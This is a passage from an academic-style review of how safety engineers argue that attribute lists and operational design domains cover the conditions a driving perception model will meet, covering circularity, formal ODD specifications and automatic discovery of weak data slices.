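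Every argument has to stop somewhere, so a regress is not fatal by itself, but it matters where the argument stops. In SMIRK's simulator, it can stop at the scripts. Borg and colleagues note that nothing appears in a scenario unless their scripts add it, so anyone who reads the scripts can confirm which objects the detector will encounter. Yin similarly argues that completeness is available only for properties that somebody can specify formally. For questions about the open world, a checker can show at most that its answers agree with the evidence so far.

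A real road has no scripts to read, and Borg and colleagues expect data management to be one of the two stages of their safety case that would change most in a move to a real vehicle. Occlusion shows why. Their data requirements call for partial views of pedestrians, but the ODD contains nothing that could hide one, so they count pedestrians as occluded when the edge of the image cuts them off. A parked van would hide a pedestrian differently, but an attribute list could use the same word, "occlusion", for both cases.

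So the regress is harmless in a closed world or where an outside body has published the list, as with the signs in the Highway Code. For conditions on an open road, the regress usually ends in expert judgement, and the value of that judgement depends on what the experts know that the people who wrote the list did not.

### When the check has the same blind spot

Kroth and colleagues describe a method for building a driving dataset. Engineers work out which scenarios matter for a truck, define an ODD from them, look for gaps in existing datasets and plan recordings to fill those gaps. They then evaluate the new recordings against the same ODD and repeat the process until coverage is adequate. The engineers therefore use one ODD both to choose what to record and to judge whether they have recorded enough. If they leave a condition out of the ODD, they won't plan recordings of it, and their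 evaluation won't reveal that it is missing.

Kroth and colleagues do use some outside knowledge. OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, can show them where to find cobbled streets, low bridges and tram crossings, and a weather service provides the conditions on a given day. But engineers still have to think of cobbled streets before they can look them up. There is no such source for temporary changes to the road, although Kroth and colleagues count construction sites among the important situations for trucks.

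Yin's general rule is that a reference's errors must not be correlated with those of the system under test. A second language model's answer is external to the first model but not independent of it, because both models make similar errors. Yin doesn't apply the rule to attribute lists, but it is easy to extend to them. A reviewer who trained in the same field as the list's author and has read the same accident reports has much the same gaps in knowledge.

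Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. They are writing about safety work in general, but checking a dataset's coverage against an incomplete attribute list seems to be a clear case.

The degree of dependence varies, largely according to how the developers got their data. Suppose that 1% of stop signs stand in front of red brick. A car that records 10,000 signs in ordinary traffic will record about 100 with brick behind them, even if brick isn't on the attribute list. The coverage count won't show the brick, but the model can at least learn from those images. If engineers script the data instead, a factor missing from the list will tend to be missing from the data too. When they generate 10,000 images from the six listed attributes, the number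 with brick depends on the simulator's scenery and may well be zero.

Mixing the two methods doesn't necessarily solve this. Banks and Ashmore, who work at Dstl, imagine a drone that has to detect when it has landed on rough ground. Its developers can record only a limited number of landings, so they use a program to generate many more from those recordings. This gives them far more data but doesn't widen the range of weather and terrain it covers, which Banks and Ashmore warn is likely to be too narrow in the original landings. They also warn that the program can amplify the resulting bias.

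The value of a check can be put in numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 0.30 probability that the list omits a serious factor. A check would expose such a factor with probability *d*, and it never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the probability that a serious factor is missing becomes

0.30 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.30 × (1 − *d*) + 0.70]

The numerator is the chance that a factor is missing and the check overlooks it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that no factor is missing.

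| Kind of check | Chance of exposing a missing factor | Probability of a missing factor after a clean result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counting samples against the list | 0 | 0.30 |
| Review by people with nearly the same blind spots | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Search by people with very different knowledge | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The count leaves the probability of a missing factor at 0.30 because it passes equally often whether or not a factor is missing. Competent people put real work into the first review, but it barely lowers that probability. To lower it to 0.05, a check would need to detect a missing factor about 88% of the time.

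More reviewers help only if their blind spots differ. If ten reviewers each have an independent 0.1 chance of spotting the factor and none of them finds anything, the probability falls to about 0.13, compared with 0.28 for a single reviewer or for ten with exactly the same blind spots. It would take empirical study to learn how much separate teams overlap in practice.

False alarms also weaken a check. If reviewers object half the time whether or not anything is missing, their silence is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 0.30.

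### Ontological uncertainty

Collecting more data may not make up for a doubtful attribute list. Gansch and Adee explain why in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2020), using an imaginary universe that seems to contain two planets and nothing else. An astronomer can calculate the orbits from Newton's laws, or watch for a long time and estimate how often each planet is in each region of space. In the second model, a planet's position at a given moment is a matter of chance, which Gansch and Adee call aleatory uncertainty. The estimates are also rough after only a few observations. The astronomer knows this and can improve them by observing more, so this part of the uncertainty is epistemic.

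Then the planets begin to move in a way that neither model allows, because there is a third planet. Before then, the astronomer's uncertainty was also ontological, which Gansch and Adee define as "complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect of the system". More precise figures for two planets would not have removed it, because the astronomer needed a new model with three.

Stop-sign data involve the same two problems. Ten images in heavy rain give engineers a rough idea of how well the detector works in rain, and a thousand give them a good one. They can't learn anything about brick walls from either set. They can reasonably suspect that some factor is missing, and even estimate the probability that one is, as in the example above, without knowing what it is or how many images of it they need.

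Gansch and Adee, who work at Bosch, admit that the line between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred, and they suggest surprise at new behaviour as a rough test. They also argue that developers of autonomous systems in an open environment can never completely disregard ontological uncertainty, so they want the safety case to show that its writers have addressed it properly. A high coverage score cannot show this, however many samples each cell contains.

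### What defenders can fairly say

Defenders of relative completeness can reply that every engineering claim is relative to some model. Gansch and Adee would agree with that much. They start from the cybernetic principle that nobody can control a system well without a model of it, and they note that a model always leaves out some detail. Similarly, programmers prove that a program meets its specification, and no one calls the proof circular just because the specification might be wrong.

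This reply answers the objection that the claim is relative, but it works less well against the objection that the attribute list is not independent. As Yin points out, the specification in traditional verification does not depend on the program under analysis. An attribute list is similarly independent if it comes from the safety requirements, accident records or another organisation. SMIRK's list is partly independent, since Borg and colleagues adapted most of their completeness requirements from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings, but its eight pedestrian types are not.

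Defenders can also say that an explicit attribute list gives critics something to challenge, but this seems to me only partly right unless the list is public.

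## Deriving the list from a formal description of the operating environment

Engineers can derive an attribute list instead of drawing it up from memory. They start with a category that covers everything and divide it step by step into a tree of narrower ones. For example, every object a car meets is either fixed in place or able to move, and everything that can move is either a road user or something else. If the branches at each step don't overlap and together cover every possibility, every object belongs somewhere in the tree, even one the engineers have never thought of. A defender of completeness claims can then argue that the list premise rests on logic, not on the experience that guided the data collection.

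Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, works this out for automatic trains, starting from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of thing in a domain, their properties and their relations. Wiesbrock asks the same questions of every situation, such as which signals are present, what state they are in and how far along the track they stand. Two situations are equivalent if all the answers match. This divides the ODD into classes, with every situation in exactly one. The cells of a coverage grid are classes of this kind.

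But a class can contain very different situations. Wiesbrock therefore adapts a rule from software testing, the uniformity hypothesis, under which engineers keep dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples in a class. Suppose one class holds all images of unobstructed stop signs on clear days. Red brick stands behind 1% of the signs, and the detector misses half of those but only 2% of the others. It still finds 97.5% of the signs in the class, above a 95% requirement, and every image has its place in the structure, so nobody would notice that the detector does badly on signs in front of red brick.

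So the classes in a derived list must exhaust the ODD, and samples in the same class must be alike in whatever affects the system. Logic can guarantee only the first requirement. Wiesbrock admits that engineers with realistic resources can hardly refine the classes systematically enough to meet the second, and recommends making them as fine as possible.

### Six layers of a street

The six-layer model is a common starting point for road traffic. It grew out of PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to city streets.

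| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance objects | Lanes, markings, signs, traffic lights |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails, street lamps |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, covered markings, fallen trees |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, balls |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, wet or icy roads |
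| 6. Digital information | Messages between vehicles, the current state of a traffic light |

Scholtes and colleagues give rules for deciding which layer something belongs to. A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands by the road, layer 4 while it is falling, and layer 3 once it lies on the road. A traffic light's post and lamps belong to layer 1, but its change from red to green belongs to layer 6.

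The layers would help the stop-sign detector's engineers. None of their six attributes describes a building, but layer 2 includes buildings, and the model lets engineers describe what each object is made of. Unlike a workshop that starts with a blank sheet, working through the layers in order prompts people to consider walls even if they don't remember an accident that involved one.

The layers are less reliable as proof that nothing is missing. Scholtes and colleagues call their own table of entities incomplete, and it includes an entry for "miscellaneous objects such as balls, coke cans etc." The number of layers has also grown. An early version had four, a later one had five, and digital information became the sixth in 2018. The motorway version did not explicitly mention buildings beside the road. Engineers who checked their data against any of these versions would have had no reason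 to look for what the next one added.

The model also leaves out anything that depends on a particular observer or vehicle. Scholtes and colleagues want an objective description of the street, so they exclude occlusion, because a van that hides a pedestrian from one driver may not hide the pedestrian from another. They also exclude the friction coefficient, because it depends on the tyre as well as the road. Engineers can calculate these properties from the layers, but they have to decide to do so. Similarly, the stop sign is in layer 1 and the brick wall is in layer 2, but whether one appears in front of the other depends on where the camera is.

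This is a large omission for a camera system. Scholtes and colleagues acknowledge that machine perception may need additions to the model, including reflections, dirt and the materials of objects other than the road surface, which they leave to future work. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) describes a formal ontology that adds more detailed entities, properties and relations to the layers. This makes the description more precise, but people still have to choose the entries.

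### Everything else

Anyone can make a list exhaustive by adding a class for everything else. A list of cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians omits some objects on a road, but adding "any other object" covers the rest. If S is the set of all objects and C₁, …, Cₖ are the named classes, the leftover class is S \ (C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ). Together with the named classes it makes up S by definition, so engineers can be sure the list is exhaustive without knowing anything about roads.

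For the same reason, the leftover class doesn't specify what to collect. If the data requirement is ten images of "any other object", ten photographs of drinks cans will satisfy it, and the data could contain no mattress, loose wheel or shopping trolley.

A leftover class can be good enough if the system treats everything in it alike. A car that brakes for any solid object above a certain size doesn't have to distinguish a mattress from a trolley, provided its sensors detect both equally well. The uniformity demand still applies, because the developers have to show that the sensors do so.

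Some methods have a leftover class that is harder to see. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, object that hand-written tags rely heavily on expert knowledge and cannot reveal scenarios outside the tags. They instead train a neural network on the HighD motorway recordings to find the categories. The network places each scenario in the category whose stored pattern is nearest, so every scenario gets a category, however strange it is.

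This method needs less expertise than tagging, but the researchers still choose the number of categories in advance. They also choose the inputs, which are vehicle positions, vehicle speeds and a label for what the target vehicle does next, so glare is still left out.

Roßberg and colleagues then estimate how much data they would need to include a category they haven't seen. They assume this imaginary category has probability p and use the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get at least one of everything. For this category alone, the chance of at least one example in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, that chance reaches 95% at 2,995 scenarios. But someone would still have to recognise the example as new, and the nearest-pattern rule would assign it to an existing category.

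### Looking for a counterexample

Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, try to provide some separate evidence that the structure is exhaustive. They distinguish completeness from coverage. A scenario concept, which is a set of scenario categories with their definitions and relations, is either complete or not. Coverage measures how well a set of scenarios or parameter values represents the ODD. In the VerticalCAS study, the 2.62% figure measures coverage, while whether five variables are enough to describe an encounter is a question of completeness.

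Under their definition, a concept is sufficiently complete for a use case if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. Which situations are relevant depends on the system. Radar cannot detect colour, so a concept without colours can be complete for a function that uses only radar. The same concept would be incomplete for a camera that has trouble with red signs on red brick.

To argue for completeness, Glasmacher and colleagues break the claim into smaller goals and state a strategy for each. They then look for evidence that a goal has not been met. One goal, for example, is that a set of "base scenarios" captures every elementary relation between the ego vehicle and another road user, such as following it. The counter-hypothesis is that some relation has no base scenario. If the evidence supports the counter-hypothesis, either the strategy or the concept is faulty, and if the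 evidence refutes it, they keep the strategy. They would also collect concerns from regulators, simulation engineers, customers and the public, and test those in the same way.

Deriving the list from a formal description of the operating environment is better than asking experts whether the list looks complete, because somebody has to specify what would count as evidence against its completeness. Glasmacher and colleagues require positive rules for assigning scenarios, which describe what belongs to a category rather than include whatever remains. Otherwise, a leftover category would absorb every counterexample. They reject a division into vehicles and non-vehicles, for example, unless someone can prove that it is sufficient for the system.

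They tried the method on inD, a set of drone recordings from four urban junctions in Germany with 13,499 trajectories of road users. Using their rules, they found 59,253 base scenarios, and every second of the recordings had at least one. They conclude that the base scenarios are complete for inD at the chosen level of abstraction, but they say that inD itself is far from complete for any reasonable ODD.

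The trial could have failed, so the result is evidence about how road users move at those four junctions. It is much weaker evidence about other places. If one junction in five had a layout that produced some new kind of interaction, four junctions chosen at random would all lack it 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The number of new types of base scenario also levelled off as the researchers worked through the recordings, but that may only mean that there were few types left to find at these four junctions.

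Glasmacher and colleagues also checked whether they could rebuild the recorded movements from their scenario parameters. The rebuilt paths differed slightly from the real ones. They couldn't say whether the differences were acceptable, because that depends on the system, and they had assumed only a generic one.

That generic system responds only to the movements of other road users, and the trial excludes perception altogether, so it could not have exposed brick walls, glare or a dirty lens as missing factors. This simplification may be reasonable for software that plans a path around other vehicles, but it removes most of what the completeness claim is about for a collection of training images. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026), a later paper, has a similar focus. It considers classes in which only the actors' dynamic states vary, while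 the road, the roadside, the actors involved and the environmental conditions stay fixed.

According to Glasmacher and colleagues, argument alone can expose inconsistencies and turn up plausible scenarios that the concept specifies but nobody has yet recorded. They say that unforeseen scenarios require external input. This is because a deduction only draws out what its definitions already contain. They add that a conclusion about completeness holds for a given state of knowledge, so engineers should check it again as new types of road user and new road layouts appear.

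Their colleagues in VVM, a German project on testing automated vehicles in cities, made similar admissions. The project's position paper, VVM (2023), describes the argument that scenarios cover the ODD as "not fully formalized", in contrast to the project's formal tools for verification. Neurohr (2021), in *Criticality Analysis*, states that the project's search for conditions associated with danger in traffic assumes that the number of such conditions is limited and manageable, and that the relevant ones leave traces in a growing body of data. Whether the second assumption holds depends on what the sensors record.

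### When the specification is silent

Formal descriptions also let engineers work out how an omission affects the safety claim. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) starts with attributes A₁, …, Aₙ and a set of possible values for each, D₁, …, Dₙ. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of these values, D₁ × … × Dₙ. The ODD is the subset that satisfies a specification made up of statements about the attributes.

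Shakeri's example is a car that may drive only on motorways with no pedestrians and at no more than 60 km/h. If we ignore speed, there are six combinations, because there are three types of road and a pedestrian is either present or absent. The specification allows one of them.

The specification doesn't mention the weather. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification allows every value of an attribute it doesn't mention. If engineers add the seven kinds of weather from the AMLAS road-sign example to the operational domain, there are 42 combinations, and the specification allows seven of them, including a motorway in heavy snow.

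If developers forget to mention weather in the description, they have fewer kinds of data to collect but claim that the car is safe in more conditions. They could reach 100% coverage with images from a single sunny afternoon, even though the safety case also covers snow.

The omission carries over to the vehicle in service. Shakeri describes monitoring as checking whether the conditions the car measures satisfy the specification, and gives the example of a vehicle that can't detect smoke. If its specification doesn't mention smoke, the car can drive into thick smoke and the monitor will still report that the car is within its ODD.

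The permissive assumption applies to attributes that appear in the description of the operational domain but not in the specification. If an attribute is missing from both, there is nothing to set a limit on. Shakeri accepts that the choice of attributes depends on the level of abstraction. One standard might include the type of asphalt because it affects handling, and another might leave it out as too fine a detail, even though cars built to that standard will still drive on every type of asphalt.

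Engineers can instead define the ODD restrictively, so that it contains only what they have explicitly specified, as in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025). *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) recommends a restrictive default for farm machinery, so that an attribute nobody mentions is outside the ODD. Forgetting an attribute then narrows the safety claim, which seems much safer.

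However, the agricultural rule is permissive about sub-attributes. Once engineers mention an attribute, the rule includes all its unmentioned sub-attributes. If they list tractors, they allow tractors of every colour and power unless they add a limit, such as green tractors under 200 kW. This would be hard to avoid, because engineers can exclude kinds of object they haven't mentioned, but they can't exclude every unmentioned property when every scene has some. There is always something behind a stop sign, so a rule that excluded signs with an unlisted background would exclude all signs.

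A restrictive ODD also helps only if the vehicle can detect when it has left the ODD. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* recommends using the ODD to limit the scope of the safety case, but adds that developers must then ensure that the vehicle stays within it. A vehicle can't easily detect an exit caused by a condition that its developers never thought to measure.

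### From a list to a chain of causes

Engineers can derive attributes by studying how the sensors work as well as by classifying the contents of a street. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) traces each perception error from a source in the environment, through the stage of perception that it disturbs, to its effect. In ISO 21448, triggering conditions are conditions in a situation that set off hazardous behaviour by the system.

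Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is an example. The light travels through the air, reflects off an object and returns to the receiver. Rain and snow can send light back too early as it travels through the air. The object's transparency, colour and roughness affect the reflection. The sensor's resolution and mounting position limit what it can detect, so it can miss a small obstacle or a distant pothole. Engineers can identify these stages from physics without having seen a failure at any of them.

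Xing and colleagues applied the method to a self-driving street sweeper and identified 87 triggering conditions. They tested 20 in the field, and eight caused risky behaviour. This high yield suggests that the method finds real dangers, but testing conditions from the list can't show how many important ones are missing from it.

The physical derivation also stops before the recognition algorithm. Xing and colleagues consider a theoretical analysis of the algorithm impractical, so for that stage they reason from general visual features such as texture, colour and shape. They point out that an object can be hard to recognise if it resembles its background, and they cite the 2016 crash in which a Tesla's cameras failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky. The same reasoning would lead the stop-sign engineers to red brick, but not to a failure with no obvious visual explanation,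 such as one caused by a detector that had learned to rely on the pole under the sign.

Engineers can also work backwards from accidents. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) derives attributes from hazards using causal chains and fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to combinations of causes. It then expresses the attributes in a formal ontology, which defines "heavy rain" as at least 0.77 centimetres an hour. The axioms require every class of condition to have an attribute, and every attribute to have a unit and a limit. Software can therefore find an entry with no unit, but it can't detect that a condition is missing if nobody has named it.

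Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose a more ambitious structure. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and a term for all other influences:

X = f(direct causes of X, U)

For a stop sign, the causal model might make contrast in the image depend on rain and daylight, and make detection depend on contrast and the sign's apparent size. A flat list would include rain and daylight but would not show that both affect the detector through contrast. Knowing this, engineers can ask what else reduces contrast, which may well include the background. They also have a reason to test rain and dusk together, since each worsens the other's effect.

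A causal model can also answer questions about deliberate changes. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility is correlated with collisions. A safety case has to establish how worsening visibility affects safety, and a correlation can't show this.

Zou and colleagues combine causal links with fixed constraints and probabilities. Their models represent conditions both inside the system and in its surroundings, whereas the six-layer model describes only the surroundings. They argue that this makes it possible to trace hazards and pass safety requirements down through a system, in driving and in other fields, and they illustrate the method with driving examples. They claim to reduce uncertainty, not remove it, and they want monitoring during operation to counteract the AI model's remaining weaknesses.

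The term U also adds uncertainty, because it works much like a leftover class. If the background isn't in the model, its effect on contrast becomes part of U, where it looks like random variation. An unlisted factor that affects two variables, known as a hidden common cause, creates more trouble. Modellers often assume that the U terms are independent, and a hidden common cause makes that assumption false. They may then draw an arrow between two variables that don't influence each other, as in the earlier example of dense traffic and missed detections.

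### Where derivation is enough

Derivation answers the circularity objection when something other than the engineers' experience settles both demands. This is easy in a small closed system. If a component has one switch with three positions and one door sensor with two readings, it has six possible input states. Engineers can test all six, and there are no differences within a class to worry about because each class has only one member. If the output also depends on earlier inputs, the engineers have to include those in the state, but the number of states may still be manageable.

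Known physics can do the same for part of a larger problem. The limits on closing speed in VerticalCAS apply to unrecorded encounters as long as the assumptions about the two aircraft hold. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver3.0* likewise sets out a "Physics Principles Approach Process" after discussing the problems of long-distance driving tests and scenarios sorted from stored data.

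Railways are an intermediate case. Trains follow fixed tracks, and the most important area is the clearance gauge, the space around the track that has to stay free. Wiesbrock considers it easier to describe than a road, and represents a line as a series of sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. For simplicity, the example ignores the line's vertical profile. Every line still falls into exactly one class, but a level line and a steep one can fall into the same class, even though gradient affects braking distance. This is harmless in a demonstration, but in a safety case the classification would be exhaustive and still omit a relevant factor. Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024), who also work on automated trains, aim to show in *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* that an ODD is *sufficiently* complete. They regard an inadequate ODD as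 a major safety concern for the whole development.

On open roads, the circularity objection applies again, this time to the choice of structure. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) observes that most work represents the ODD as an n-dimensional space. Logic can divide each dimension without gaps, but engineers choose the dimensions. Lists of outcomes, such as the ways a car can hit something, are easier to make exhaustive than lists of causes. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) concludes that a complex system in an open context will never be perfectly valid, and that developers have to keep validating it after release.

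Engineers could avoid choosing dimensions by describing the input at the lowest level. A camera image of six million numbers, each with 256 possible values, is one of 256^6,000,000 possible images. That set is finite and exhaustive, so it includes every image of a brick wall the camera could record. But the number of images has more than 14 million digits, so nobody could collect a meaningful share of them. To get a list short enough to use, engineers have to decide which images count as alike, which requires knowing what affects the detector.

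## Adding attributes by analysing the trained model's errors

Engineers can find out what affects a detector by studying its mistakes. For the stop-sign detector, they would test the trained model on labelled images, pick out the signs it missed and look for features that many of them share. Suppose many of the missed signs stand in front of red brick. The engineers guess that the brick is causing the misses, add "background" to the attribute list, collect more images of signs against brick, retrain the detector and test it again. They repeat this until they meet some stopping rule.

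Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a similar loop for building test sets. They pick a measure of data quality, such as coverage of the ODD, and collect new samples if the data fall short of a target. They then check whether the component scores worse on the enlarged test set. A lower score is desirable here because it means the new samples expose weaknesses the old ones didn't. The score fell in both of their case studies, a stop sign recogniser and a component that finds railway track in images.

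Car makers run an industrial version of this, the "data flywheel". *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers flag a model's wrong predictions, relabel those images, retrain the model and redeploy it. This can improve the model without improving the attribute list. If the developers feed the missed brick images back into training but never add "background" to the list, the detector gets better while the safety case still rests on six attributes, none of which covers brick. The loop bears on the list premise only if someone works out what the errors have in common.

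### What a model's errors can add

Analysing a model's errors partly addresses the objection that completeness depends on which attributes engineers choose. A detector can miss a sign in front of brick even if nobody thought of brick as an attribute, and the miss will appear in the test results as long as a person has marked where the sign is.

Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reported that a neural network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon is roughly cone-shaped. Experts could review an ODD carefully and still not list "objects that resemble part of an R66" as an attribute.

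Still, the engineers choose the test images and decide which errors to count. If they count only missed signs, a detector that mistakes red shop fronts for stop signs will pass. Such a limit can be reasonable. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) covers only missed detections, because a description of everything a detector might mistake for a pedestrian would have to include most other objects in the scene.

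Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), think missing attributes are only part of the problem. People describe an operating domain by what they find variable or difficult, whereas a neural network works on arrays of numbers. The inputs it handles well may therefore have boundaries that no person would draw. They give the example of the detector YOLO v5 labelling street art on a building as a bus. In their view, tightening the human description or adding more data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may create false confidence.

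They propose to start from the human description, use it to design and train the model, and then analyse the model to find the domain it has in effect learned. Safety engineers would compare the two and try to manage each gap elsewhere in the system. They would retrain only if a gap were severe and they had no better way to handle it. In operation, they would monitor for the gaps they had found, rather than assume that conditions that are hard for people, such as fog and rain, are also the ones that are hard for the model.

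This short position paper has no experiment, and Ryan and McDermid admit they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be". They leave the method of interrogation to future work building on existing research. They expect that translating a model's internal representation into terms a safety analyst can use will be hard, and note that retraining may shift the learned domain, so the analysis would have to change too.

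If they are right, a list approved by independent experts could still be a poor guide to the model, because its attributes might not match the differences that affect the model's output. But an attribute has to be something a person can recognise and collect data for. The practical question is therefore how often people can turn a model's errors into usable attributes, and there is a fair amount of evidence on that.

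### Searching for weak groups automatically

A slice is a group of inputs that share some property, and slice discovery is the automatic search for slices on which a model does badly. The search is difficult because the inputs must share a property. The set of all missed signs has a 100% error rate, but engineers learn nothing new from it.

Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Domino*, is a much-cited example. It works in three steps:

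1. **Embed.** A second model, such as CLIP, converts each test image into a list of numbers, or vector. CLIP learned from images and their captions, so pictures and phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. **Slice.** The algorithm assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden groups. Images in a group have vectors that lie close together, and they tend to have the same true label and the same prediction from the model under test. The algorithm searches for the groups that best fit the data.
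3. **Describe.** It averages the vectors in each group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then returns the phrase whose vector best matches the remainder. With luck, missed stop signs minus stop signs in general leaves something close to "brick wall".

In the second step, the algorithm maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where j is a group, zᵢ is the vector for image i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. The user sets γ. A high value favours groups with the same kind of error, and a low value favours groups that look alike.

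The phrases in the third step come from another list that somebody had to prepare. If that list doesn't contain "brick", Domino can still return the images, but a person has to name them.

To test such methods, researchers set up cases with known weaknesses and count how many the method finds. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, the model did badly on a known group, for instance because the group was rare in the training data or often mislabelled. Domino found the group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked name was correct for 35% to 41% of the groups, depending on the type of weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give practitioners a false sense of security.

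In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied what makes a weakness hard to find. They trained 100 models to say whether a simple drawing contained a square, and gave the training images wrong labels for chosen combinations of features, such as a square together with a striped circle. This gave each model one to three weaknesses that the researchers knew exactly. They then did something similar with photographs, with planted weaknesses such as "elephants with people".

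| Method | Planted weaknesses found in drawings | Planted weaknesses found in photographs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

PlaneSpot is the researchers' own method. The methods did worse on photographs than on drawings, even though the pass mark was lower. For drawings, a method had to recover at least 80% of a planted group, using only candidate groups in which at least 80% of the images belonged to the planted group. For photographs, both thresholds were 50%. The methods also did worse when a model had several weaknesses, which they tended to merge, and most did worse when a weakness was more specific. Both are problems for road data, where an overlooked condition is probably quite specific and unlikely to be the only one.

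A newer method, from *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), outperforms Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot on a public benchmark with 886 settings. Other methods use language models to propose attributes before searching for errors. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) show such a model pairs of images and ask how they differ. They criticise earlier tools for concentrating on the main object, so they also ask for attributes of the background and the whole image. For stop signs, this could well produce the missing attribute.

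In *GH-ESD*, a method developed at Apple, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) go beyond single attributes by having a language model write whole hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Another model scores how well each object in the test images fits a hypothesis, and the method keeps the hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises. To evaluate it, three senior researchers studied the errors of five vision models on more than 12,000 images and defined 42 weak groups, half of them for object detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the groups.

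On the detection groups, the method produced 102 hypotheses. These covered 90% of the experts' groups, and 74% of the hypotheses were relevant to a group. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of attributes, which covered 71% of the groups, and only 36% of the combinations were relevant. A combination such as "truck" and "dumpster" cannot express that a dumpster *looks like* a truck, and a flat attribute list has the same limitation.

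The 90% means that the method found most of the groups that three experts had already noticed and described. Zhang and colleagues replaced every other model error in the benchmark with the correct answer. Nobody knows what share of the weaknesses overlooked by the experts the method would find, which is the share that matters for an attribute list.

Another of their results weakens the case for errors as an independent source of attributes. The method scored 0.62 on the main accuracy measure when it used only hypotheses that the language model generated from a description of the task, 0.21 when it used only hypotheses from the images, and 0.73 when it used both. Most of the ideas that worked came from general knowledge about what makes detection hard, and the errors mainly helped sort good ideas from bad. This is still useful, because a language model's knowledge is broader than any one team's,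 but it is more like consulting a well-read colleague than discovering attributes from the errors themselves.

### Searching within the list

Safety engineers may prefer a search that returns attributes they already use. Gannamaneni and colleagues take the dimensions of an ODD as given, have CLIP label every image along each one, and look for single values and pairs of values with high error rates. In one test, a classifier had to recognise a person in each of 202,599 celebrity portraits, and it was right 94.4% of the time. The seven worst groups all involved hats, apparently because the classifier treated the hat as the main object and labelled the picture "artifact".

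Automatic labels make such weaknesses look milder than they are. Suppose only 60% of the images that CLIP labels "brick" really show brick, and the detector misses 50% of the signs in those images and 2% of the signs in the rest. The measured miss rate for "brick" will be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 31%, although the true rate is 50%. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this by checking 60 images per attribute by hand.

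They found the hats because "wearing hat" was on their list. They acknowledge that their method can find weaknesses only along the dimensions it starts with, and that an incomplete ODD limits every approach of this kind. Such a search can show that a combination of listed attributes needs more data or finer values, but it cannot add an attribute to the list.

A search within the list produces clearly named groups but no new attributes. Methods that ignore the list can in principle find new groups, but their results are harder to use, and nobody may be able to name the groups. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on the same portraits, its top group contained 64% of all the people the classifier had missed, which is too broad to suggest any particular remedy.

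### Can people name the groups?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step. They asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of 20 photographs and describe where the model did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. Three students saw each of the 60 groups, which gave 180 descriptions.

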